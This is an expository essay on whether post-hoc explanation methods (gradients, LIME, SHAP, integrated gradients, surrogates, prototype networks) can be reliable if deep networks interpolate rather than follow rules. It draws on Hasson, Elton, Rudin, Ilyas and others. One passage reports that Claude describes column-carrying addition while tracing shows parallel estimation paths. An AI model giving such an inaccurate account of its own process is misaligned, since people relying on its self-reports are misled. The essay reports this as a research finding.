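# Are post-hoc explanations of deep networks reliable if the networks interpolate instead of following rules?

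## What post-hoc explanations are and what reliability would require

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, produced after training and usually by a method outside the model's own computation. A doctor might use one to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis, and a developer might use one to find a fault. The most familiar kind scores each part of the input. For example, a sneeze might count towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue against it. Researchers have long disagreed about how far to trust these explanations, and they disagree more sharply about deep neural networks, because some hold that these networks succeed by interpolating between very many examples rather than by working out rules. A rule here is a short statement that gives the output for every input in some domain, including inputs unlike the training data. If a network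 follows no rule, it is unclear what a short explanation of it would describe.

### Why the code does not help

A deep network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, millions in a modest image classifier and many billions in a large language model. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the usual construction, in which neurons are arranged in layers and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on the training examples.

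In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the decision rule. A lender's code might contain a line that refuses any applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income, and anyone who reads that line knows why an applicant was refused. A network's code contains only instructions to multiply, add and apply the nonlinear function, and these are much the same whether the network sorts X-rays or writes verse. What the network does depends on its weights, which no person chose. An engineer with the file can print every intermediate number, but the numbers have no labels and there are too many to read. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its model Claude performs billions of computations for each word it writes. Examining one neuron at a time may not solve this, because single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated,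 as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation, and much of the later debate depends on this distinction. Transparency concerns how the model works. For example, a person might be able to step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, or give each parameter an intuitive meaning. Post-hoc explanation is whatever else one can learn from the model after the fact, and it may not reveal how the model works. Lipton did not consider simple-looking models inherently transparent, since a rule list with thousands of entries can be harder to understand than a compact network. He also pointed out that people's accounts of their own decisions are post-hoc explanations, because the process that makes a decision may be separate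 from the one that justifies it.

### The families of method

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, such as its score for "car", and $x_1,\dots,x_d$ are the input features, such as pixels, words or table columns. Four of the families below produce feature attributions, which give each feature a score for one output. Several of them need a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image.

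The simplest method, the gradient map, scores each feature $i$ by the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, or its square, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that feature. For an image, the scores form a heat map. Montavon and colleagues point out that such a map shows what would make the picture more or less of a car, not what makes it a car. The method can also miss a feature entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have produced the output.

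A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits one near a single input. It switches off random subsets of words or image patches, records the network's output each time, gives more weight to the variants closest to the original, and then fits a model $g$, usually a linear one with few terms:

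$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between $g$ and $f$ under the closeness weights $\pi_x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In one demonstration, a classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

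SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The score for feature $i$ is the average change in expected output when $i$ is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features could be revealed. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, this is the only additive scoring that meets three conditions. The scores must account for the whole output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when its contribution grows. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice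 the values are usually estimates.

Integrated gradients, the proposal of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. In the flat-function case above, with a baseline of 0, the method gives $x$ a score of 1 because the line passes through the region where the function increases.

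Rule extraction tries to explain the whole model rather than one output. The analyst fits a decision tree or a list of if-then rules to the network's decisions and measures fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. In an older variant, the analyst looks inside the network. Barez and colleagues trace today's work on mechanisms to the 1990s, when researchers extracted finite automata (machines with a fixed list of states and transitions) from small recurrent networks.

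Some explanations describe a network's intermediate steps in terms of its internal parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for parts of a Claude model, using units that stand for one recognisable concept more often than the original model's units do. The researchers mapped which units promote which others on a given prompt, then tested the map by interfering with the corresponding activity in the original model.

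The last kind of post-hoc explanation is one that a language model writes about itself, on request or alongside its answer. Unlike the other kinds, these explanations come from the model's own computation, but they too make claims about the model's behaviour that may be true or false. They are the easiest to obtain and read. However, the same text-generating process produces both the answer and the explanation, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that this process has no access to a record of how the answer came about.

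### One function, four sets of scores

A function simple enough to understand completely shows how much an explanation depends on the choice of method. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,3)$, so the output is 6.

| Method | Question | Working | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output rise if this feature rises slightly? | $\partial f/\partial x_1=x_2$; $\partial f/\partial x_2=x_1$ | (3, 2) |
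| Removing one feature at a time | How much output goes if this feature drops to 0 and the other stays? | $6-0$ in both cases | (6, 6) |
| Shapley value | How much does this feature add, averaged over both orders of arrival? | Arriving first adds 0, arriving second adds 6 | (3, 3) |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the rise comes through this feature as both grow together from the baseline? | $2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha$; $3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha$ | (3, 3) |

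Every row is correct. The gradient ranks $x_1$ higher because an extra unit of $x_1$ adds 3 to the output, while an extra unit of $x_2$ adds only 2. The removal scores add up to 12, twice the output, because removing either factor makes the product zero, so each is assigned the full 6. The last two methods divide the output of 6 between the inputs.

Their agreement depends partly on the function. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients give $x_1$ all the credit, while the Shapley method gives each feature half. They call a preference between the two somewhat subjective. The attributions also depend on the baseline. In the earlier example, changing the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ makes both methods give $(0,6)$, because $x_1$ no longer differs from its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive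 Feature Attribution*, show the same effect at $(1,1)$ and conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, so a score means little unless one knows the comparison behind it. Methods also often rank the features of a single prediction differently on real models.

The table also omits the rule the function follows, which is simply "multiply". A linear surrogate would not find it either. The best linear fit to the four combinations of present and absent factors, weighted equally, is $-1.5+3z_1+3z_2$, where each $z$ is 1 if its factor is present and 0 if not. This fit is off by 1.5 at all four combinations, because one score per feature cannot express that neither factor counts without the other. So when a feature attribution fails to reveal a rule, that is not in itself evidence that the model has none.

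### Behaviour and mechanism

Suppose a second program computes $\frac{1}{4}\bigl[(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\bigr]$. This equals $x_1x_2$ everywhere; at $(2,3)$, for example, it is $(25-1)/4=6$. The program adds, subtracts and squares, but never multiplies the two inputs together. Every entry in the scores column stays the same for this program.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider that a virtue. They require "implementation invariance", meaning that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs must receive identical attributions. The requirement makes sense for a behavioural explanation, which is meant only to reproduce how outputs depend on inputs. Montavon and colleagues state explicitly that they seek only this kind of explanation in their tutorial. A mechanistic explanation must also describe, at least approximately, the steps the model carries out internally, so it has to distinguish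 the two programs. The idea of a mechanistic explanation comes from the philosophy of science. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adopts a definition in which a mechanism performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

Evidence for the second kind of claim usually comes from changing the network's internal activity and observing its output. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal activity they labelled "Texas" and put in activity they labelled "California", the model answered "Sacramento". A direct lookup from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not have produced that change, though they also found signs of such a shortcut alongside the two-step route through "Texas".

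Claude answers 36 + 59 correctly and, when asked how, describes adding the columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic traced the computation and found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another determining its last digit. Claude's account is therefore false as a mechanistic explanation, but it does well as a behavioural one because it predicts Claude's output wherever Claude adds correctly.

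Some philosophers object to drawing the line too firmly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the dichotomy "at best, misleading", because the search for a mechanism starts from a behaviour that needs explaining, and researchers often infer what a component does from what happens when they disturb it. This is a fair point about method, but the two claims are still different, and a reader needs to know which one an explanation makes before asking whether it is true.

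### Faithful, plausible, stable

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of the model, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers regularly confuse the two, and that the worst case is an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. A judge, for example, might take a persuasive story about a reoffending score for the model's actual reasoning. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they would distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every highlight would be false. They also argue against using human ratings to test faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether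 the explanation was true would not need it. Lipton had already warned that methods tuned to satisfy their audience may produce misleading but plausible explanations.

There is less agreement on what should replace human ratings. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a behavioural standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. If a model changes its diagnosis between two patients who differ only in age, its explanation should have mentioned age. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests make a stronger assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two multiplication programs are a counterexample. Anyone who rejects this assumption has to examine the model's internals instead of judging explanations by outputs alone. *Enhancing Understanding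 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that tests of faithfulness rely on different proxies of this kind and can reach different verdicts.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input, the training run or the method changes slightly. It is easier to measure than faithfulness, so people are tempted to use it as a substitute. But a method that always attributed the output to the top-left pixel would be perfectly stable and nearly always wrong. Conversely, a faithful local explanation has to change sharply where the model's own behaviour does, so instability counts against an explanation mainly when the model's behaviour has stayed the same.

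A reliable explanation would have to make a definite claim about the model's behaviour or mechanism, be faithful to the model in that respect, and change only when the model's behaviour or mechanism does. Few people expect an explanation to be perfectly faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted from the start that this is often impossible without describing the whole model, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation must go wrong on some inputs because it leaves things out. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

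How much an explanation must leave out depends on what the model computes. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A network that had in effect learned to multiply could be explained exactly by the word "multiplication", even if feature attributions missed it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) spells out the belief behind work on mechanisms, which is that trained networks have some description a human can understand. If that belief is wrong, any explanation short enough to read must simplify what the network does, and it is then an open question whether an explanation can be reliable when the model follows no rule a person could state.

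## The argument that networks interpolate and so have no rules to report

*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) gives a reason to think that the most successful networks follow no such rule. The three neuroscientists were writing mainly about the brain, and they thought their colleagues were wrong to search it for a few simple principles. Their evidence came from artificial networks that recognise faces and continue sentences, although no engineer had programmed rules for either task into them. In the same year Daniel Elton, a medical-imaging researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, turned their thesis into an argument about explanations.

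### Fitting a curve without finding its formula

Statistics textbooks often introduce curve fitting with noisy points scattered around a parabola, $y=\theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2x^2$. A straight line is too simple to fit them. A very flexible curve can pass through every point but swing wildly in between, because it has fitted the noise. The ideal model has only three adjustable numbers and recovers the formula, so it can also predict points far beyond the data.

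Hasson and colleagues add a model that they call "direct fit". It has far more parameters than the formula needs and follows the data closely, but a general bias toward smooth or sparse solutions keeps it from swinging between the points. It predicts new points that fall between the old ones about as well as the formula does. However, it never extracts the formula, and it has no basis for predictions outside the range of the data.

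Suppose a model interpolates between its training data, which are the exact squares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 5. It joins neighbouring points with straight lines and repeats the last value beyond 5. For an input of 2.05, it returns 4.205, the midpoint of 4.00 and 4.41, while the true square is 4.2025. For an input of 10, it returns 25 instead of 100. The explanation that this model squares its input would be off by at most 0.0025 between 0 and 5, but by 75 at 10.

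In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson and colleagues trained a network on a sine wave; the parabola is only a drawing. The network had 902 units and about 180,600 weights. They trained it on 10,000 examples with $x$ between −5 and 5, then tested it on values from −15 to 15. Its predictions lay on the sine curve inside the training range but were poor outside it. A sine function with one adjustable number would have predicted every value correctly. A second network, trained to continue waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, worked on unseen frequencies of 3 and 4 but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

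Hasson and colleagues also tried a world in which the data follow the sine formula only between −5 and 5 and an arbitrary wandering line elsewhere. When they retrained the first network on 30,000 examples from the whole range, it predicted unseen points throughout, whereas the sine formula would have failed over most of it. They think real life is more like this second world, so they see direct fit as a strength.

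Hasson and colleagues argue that any sine-like pattern inside the first network is a by-product of its training data, and that the network does not use the pattern to extrapolate. This answers the objection that the network did learn the sine function, at least between −5 and 5. If they are right, an analyst who found a sine wave inside the network would have learned something about the training set and might mistake it for the network's method. Their small demonstration shows that a network can predict well without the rule behind its data, but not how often large networks do so.

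### The interpolation zone

Hasson and colleagues call the region that the training examples span the "interpolation zone". It contains infinitely many inputs that were not in the training set. If the examples are numerous and varied enough, almost every input the network later receives will fall inside the zone, and the network's inability to extrapolate will rarely matter.

The main example for the direct-fit account is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015. It takes a colour picture of 220 by 220 pixels (145,200 numbers) and reduces it to 128 numbers that act as coordinates in a space of faces. Training moves pictures of the same person closer together and pictures of different people further apart. One of the best versions had 22 layers and 140 million parameters, and was trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people. It generalised to a million pictures of people who were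 not in the training set, and scored 95–99% on common benchmarks. According to the direct-fit account, FaceNet works without a theory of noses or cheekbones because a new face lies so close to many faces in the training set that they determine its position.

On the same account, such a network should do badly on East Asian faces if its training set held only Western ones, much as people find it harder to tell apart faces from groups they seldom see. If the training set held about 5,000 people, roughly the number a person can recognise, the network should perform more like a human. Hasson and colleagues offered these as expectations and did not report retraining FaceNet to test them.

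Hasson and colleagues also objected to the phrase "black box". In their view, a network is a glass box because nothing in it is hidden from the people who build it. People call it black because they assume it must have learned readable rules and then cannot find them. Hasson and colleagues accepted that people can also discover explicit laws and reason from them, but they left open how that ability arises from a brain that works largely by direct fit.

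### From interpolation to misleading explanations

Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, drew the consequence for post-hoc explanations. Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Large networks fit their training data exactly and still predict well on new data of the same kind.
2. They do this by interpolating locally between very many data points.
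3. Local interpolation contains no global rule.
4. Explanations that people can use consist of a few rules or high-level features, such as a cat's whiskers.
5. Such explanations can therefore at best approximate how a network's outputs depend on its inputs. They do not describe how it works, and they mislead people about inputs unlike the training data.

Researchers can check whether a network both fits its training data exactly and predicts well by measuring its errors on the training data and on new data. Elton cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with random labels. The network memorised them all, so it had enough capacity to store its training set, yet networks of this kind generalise well when the labels are correct.

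The claim about local interpolation is also empirical, but error rates alone cannot settle it because two networks with the same errors may work differently inside. Elton infers it mainly from the parabola and from double descent, in which test error falls a second time as a network grows past the size needed for an exact fit. Whether interpolation excludes a global rule is a conceptual question that depends on what "interpolation" and "rule" mean. What form a usable explanation must take is also partly a conceptual question. But anyone can test whether an explanation misleads people about new inputs by comparing its predictions with the network's outputs.

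Elton accepts that explanations can be accurate in the behavioural sense, and writes that a few readable rules can often approximate a network's outputs. But Elton objects to treating these explanations as mechanistic. People who use explanation methods are tempted to tell "just-so" stories, plausible accounts of a network's behaviour that nobody has checked against what it computes. Elton also sees a tension between accuracy and usefulness, because an account that followed the interpolation in detail would soon become meaningless to a doctor.

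Elton and colleagues, for example, trained networks to mark the first lumbar vertebra, L1, in body scans. A radiologist finds L1 by working down from the top of the spine to the last vertebra with ribs attached and then taking the next one. The networks tended to be brittle, which suggested that they were using a different method, perhaps looking for a bright object in the middle of the image or just above the kidneys. A heat map that highlighted the right vertebra could fit any of these methods, even though each would fail on different patients.

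This is a good reason to want mechanistic explanations, but it is weaker evidence that networks have no rules. Elton was guessing at what the networks did, and both guesses are short rules. The example shows how someone could credit a network with the wrong rule. Elton adds that two equally accurate networks can work differently even when only their random starting weights differed, so an explanation of one may not hold for the other.

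Later in the year Elton went further. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, held that some kinds of extrapolation "will always be out of reach to deep learning". The contrast was with scientific theories. Einstein's predicted that starlight would bend near the sun before anyone had observed it. Elton set against this a list of failures:

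- A Google system for diagnosing eye disease matched specialists in the laboratory but did very poorly in Thai clinics, where the lighting was bad and the images less sharp.
- A system that played the video game Breakout better than people failed when researchers moved the paddle 3% higher.
- A model that had learned from explosives and propellants predicted that a sugar molecule would be highly explosive.

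One would expect these cases if networks only interpolate, but also if a network had learned a crude rule, such as one tied to the exact height of the paddle. They all involve narrow systems from 2020 or earlier, so they cannot by themselves support the word "always".

### Features that people cannot see

Elton doubted that networks extract features such as a cat's whiskers, and cited an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) as evidence that they rely on much else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues studied images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They suspected that the alterations change patterns that really help to predict the class, whereas many researchers regarded the errors as flaws in the network.

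They count any function $f$ from images to numbers as a feature. If the two possible classes are $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful when it agrees with the class on average, and robust when it still does so after the most damaging small change $\delta$ that the rules of the attack allow:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0$$

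A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To find out whether such features matter, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture they chose a new class, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog, for example, might still look like a dog to anyone but now be labeled "frog". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They also ran the experiment on photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection, grouped into nine broad classes.

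| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because every dog in that training set carried the same wrong label. A network that relied on what dogs look like would therefore have misclassified dogs in ordinary photographs. The network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and it could have learned to do so only from the invisible alterations.

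Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They propose changing the training. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 pictures to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It reached 85.4% accuracy on normal photographs and 21.9% under an attack that reduced the standard network's accuracy to zero.

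The experiment supports only part of Elton's case. An explanation in terms of whiskers may well leave out much of what a classifier uses. But the invisible features worked on new photographs and for networks of other designs, so they are regularities in the data rather than quirks of particular training examples. A network could therefore apply a general rule to them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) narrows the finding further by testing whether non-robust features help under four training methods, three of which use no labels. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the full images' accuracy under every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31% under some. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This limit matters less when explaining an ordinary classifier, which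 has had that kind of training.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) raises a more direct difficulty by hypothesising that many non-robust features respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such features would be fragile but still meaningful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. So, as Ilyas and colleagues had themselves allowed, fooling a network does not show that it relies on invisible but useful patterns.

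### When the short version does not work

Someone with no view about interpolation can also doubt that short explanations exist. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. People have long written instructional books about it, but any short list of rules leaves out many others that would further improve play.

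Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is more like Go. Despite much effort, computer scientists in 2019 could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody could interpret the reduced versions either. Much smaller approximations tend to perform poorly, so they are not adequate substitutes for the original. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to the world itself. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No principle yields all these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them.

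They also doubt that a few quantities could describe a brain the way temperature and pressure describe a gas. Those two quantities are enough for most purposes, even though nobody can list the position of every atom, but the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and each cell in a brain may be unique.

Elton uses the figure of 100,000 parameters as evidence that simple models cannot replace deep networks. The figure reflects what engineers had achieved by 2019 and does not prove that they can't do better. Lillicrap and Kording say that someone may eventually understand an ImageNet network. The figure also applies to the whole network, so a short, accurate explanation of a single output might still exist.

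On this view, people can understand how a network came about. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and they suggest asking how it learns rather than how it works once trained. Hasson and colleagues explain networks by their architecture, learning rule and objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. Elton adds the data and calls the result a "meta-level explanation". It resembles an evolutionary account of animal behaviour, which explains why a species acts as it does without tracing every nerve.

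Explanations of this kind are true and fairly short, and they help engineers build the next network. But the same explanation applies to everything a network does. A lender could tell a rejected applicant which loans the model learned from and what its training rewarded, but the applicant still wouldn't know why this application failed. Elton accepts that worries about robustness and trust call for mechanistic explanations, and proposes building networks that explain themselves and warn users about unfamiliar inputs.

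### An older argument about structure

People suspected that networks lack something explanations need long before deep learning. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. It compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes symbols on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and one rule covers every expression of that form, however long. The second is a network in which a unit labelled "A and B" activates a unit labelled "A". The "A and B" unit has no part that means A. The labels are only for the reader, and the network would run the same way without them.

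They argued that spreading a representation over many units does not help, because this divides it into pieces without giving it meaningful parts in a definite arrangement. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary by switching on three features, *John-as-agent*, *loves* and *Mary-as-object*. To add the belief that Bill hates Sally, it switches on *Bill-as-agent*, *hates* and *Sally-as-object*. The same six features would also represent the beliefs that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, so they cannot distinguish the two pairs of beliefs. Using a separate feature for every combination would avoid this, but would require about as many features as there are sentences.

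Fodor and Pylyshyn also noticed that connectionists treated everyday concepts and rules as rough approximations to what a network does, and its units and connections as the exact account. Elton's conclusion about explanations is much the same. But Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticizing a theory of the mind, and they accepted that a network can implement a symbol-processing machine, just as a computer's circuits do. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recounts their view that the network's internal states would then be irrelevant to psychology, because the symbols would provide the explanation.

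Correct behaviour does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge either. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that they were describing how a system represents things. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A system that stores the four as a list will handle the language perfectly, but the list does not explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three.

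The dispute is still open. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a network trained on many small artificial languages could match people at combining invented words. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the same model struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training and was often inconsistent even on familiar kinds of problems.

In Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba turned the old argument against explainable AI. Saba reasons that an explanation needs meaning, that meaning requires being able to recover the parts from the whole, and that networks lose the parts when they combine them. For example, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could give a unit an output of 0.87, so no one could recover the parts from the 0.87 alone. But an engineer also has the inputs and the weights, and can calculate what each input contributed, though the contributions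 may not correspond to anything a person could name. Saba's worry would remain even if a network extrapolated perfectly, whereas Elton's argument depends on networks failing to do so.

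## Three other answers: replace the model, accept an approximation, or read out the mechanism

Elton wanted networks that explain themselves, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should stop using models that need a separate explanation, at least for serious decisions. Some philosophers of science reply that an explanation can be partly false and still teach us something, as many scientific models do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, doubt the problem is as deep as Elton thought. They expect to find the steps a network carries out and to confirm them by experiment.

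### Using a model that needs no explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original. So any explanation they keep alongside the original must differ from it somewhere, and they usually don't know where. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a patient or defendant cannot tell whether it is right in their own case.

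This argument works best against surrogate models that cover every input. An explanation of a single output, or of a mechanism, can be incomplete without being false. For example, the earlier model that joins stored squares with straight lines outputs the midpoint of two stored values for 2.05. That explanation is exactly correct, but it could not replace the model because it covers only one input.

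Rudin also objects that explanations can be incomplete. In one example, a heat map of the parts of a dog photograph that counted towards "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may have correctly shown which parts of the photograph mattered to the output, but neither explained why the network chose the husky label.

Her most serious example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores. Their model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that race is correlated with both age and criminal history. A linear model might therefore use race to compensate for nonlinear effects of age and criminal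 history that it cannot fit. The company keeps its formula secret, so outsiders could not inspect it to find out. In the terms used earlier, ProPublica drew a mechanistic conclusion from a behavioural explanation.

Rudin would rather have a model that people can read. One algorithm she helped to develop, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}\;+\;\lambda\times\text{number of rules in } f$$

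If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a further rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On records from Broward County in Florida, CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries in such a long questionnaire, well over half of the completed forms will contain an error.

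Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that simple models exist. A finite dataset usually allows many different models to come close to the best possible accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that if it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Elton started from the same fact and concluded that an explanation of one accurate network may not hold for another, which is compatible with Rudin's argument. Rudin offers hers as a conjecture, and the best support for it comes from cases where someone has already found the simple model. For example, the organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models predicted equally well. When Rudin worked on electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretability mattered more, because it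 exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct.

All these cases involve tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. Elton objects that the best systems for images are deep networks that nobody can read in Rudin's sense. He adds that attempts to compress image or language networks into simple models typically fail. He agrees with Rudin that nobody has rigorously established a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but he sees plenty of evidence for one in images and language. Rudin's answer is to change the network so that part of its computation is readable.

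### Networks that compare pictures

*This Looks Like That* (2018) describes such a network, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. Ordinary image-recognition layers first turn each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers, $z$. The network has also learned several prototypes for each species, and each prototype $p$ is a list of the same length. The similarity score depends on the distance between the two lists:

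$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The score is high when the lists nearly match and close to zero when they are far apart. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest score from anywhere in the photograph. It then adds these scores, with learned weights, to get a total for each species. Near the end of training, the algorithm replaces every prototype with the closest patch from a real photograph of that species, so that people can look at it. The network might then classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like one sparrow's head and its throat looks like another's.

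These comparisons produce the classification, so they are not a post-hoc explanation of it. The network also needs no rule about sparrows. It relies openly on a few examples, roughly as Hasson and colleagues think all successful networks rely on a vast number. A model can therefore be readable without following rules, as long as it makes few enough comparisons for a person to inspect. According to Rudin, prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they come from, though *This Looks Like That* reports that its model was somewhat less accurate than the best systems of the time.

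The weak point is the first step, in which ordinary layers turn patches into numbers. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained three prototype networks on bird photographs and then altered test pictures too slightly for a person to notice. The networks still identified the right species, but they gave a bird's stomach a high similarity score with the prototype of a head.

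In a second experiment, which involved no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. When they tested the networks on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The networks had relied partly on traces of compression, but their explanations still pointed to heads and feathers. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) built a bird classifier that reached 85% accuracy with prototypes taken from pictures of cars.

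So the final sum in a prototype network is what it appears to be, but "similar" may not mean what a viewer takes it to mean. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered pictures makes the comparisons more robust but somewhat reduces accuracy. They do not reject prototype networks, but they worry about using them in medicine, where a doctor may find a bad comparison harder to notice than a head matched to a stomach.

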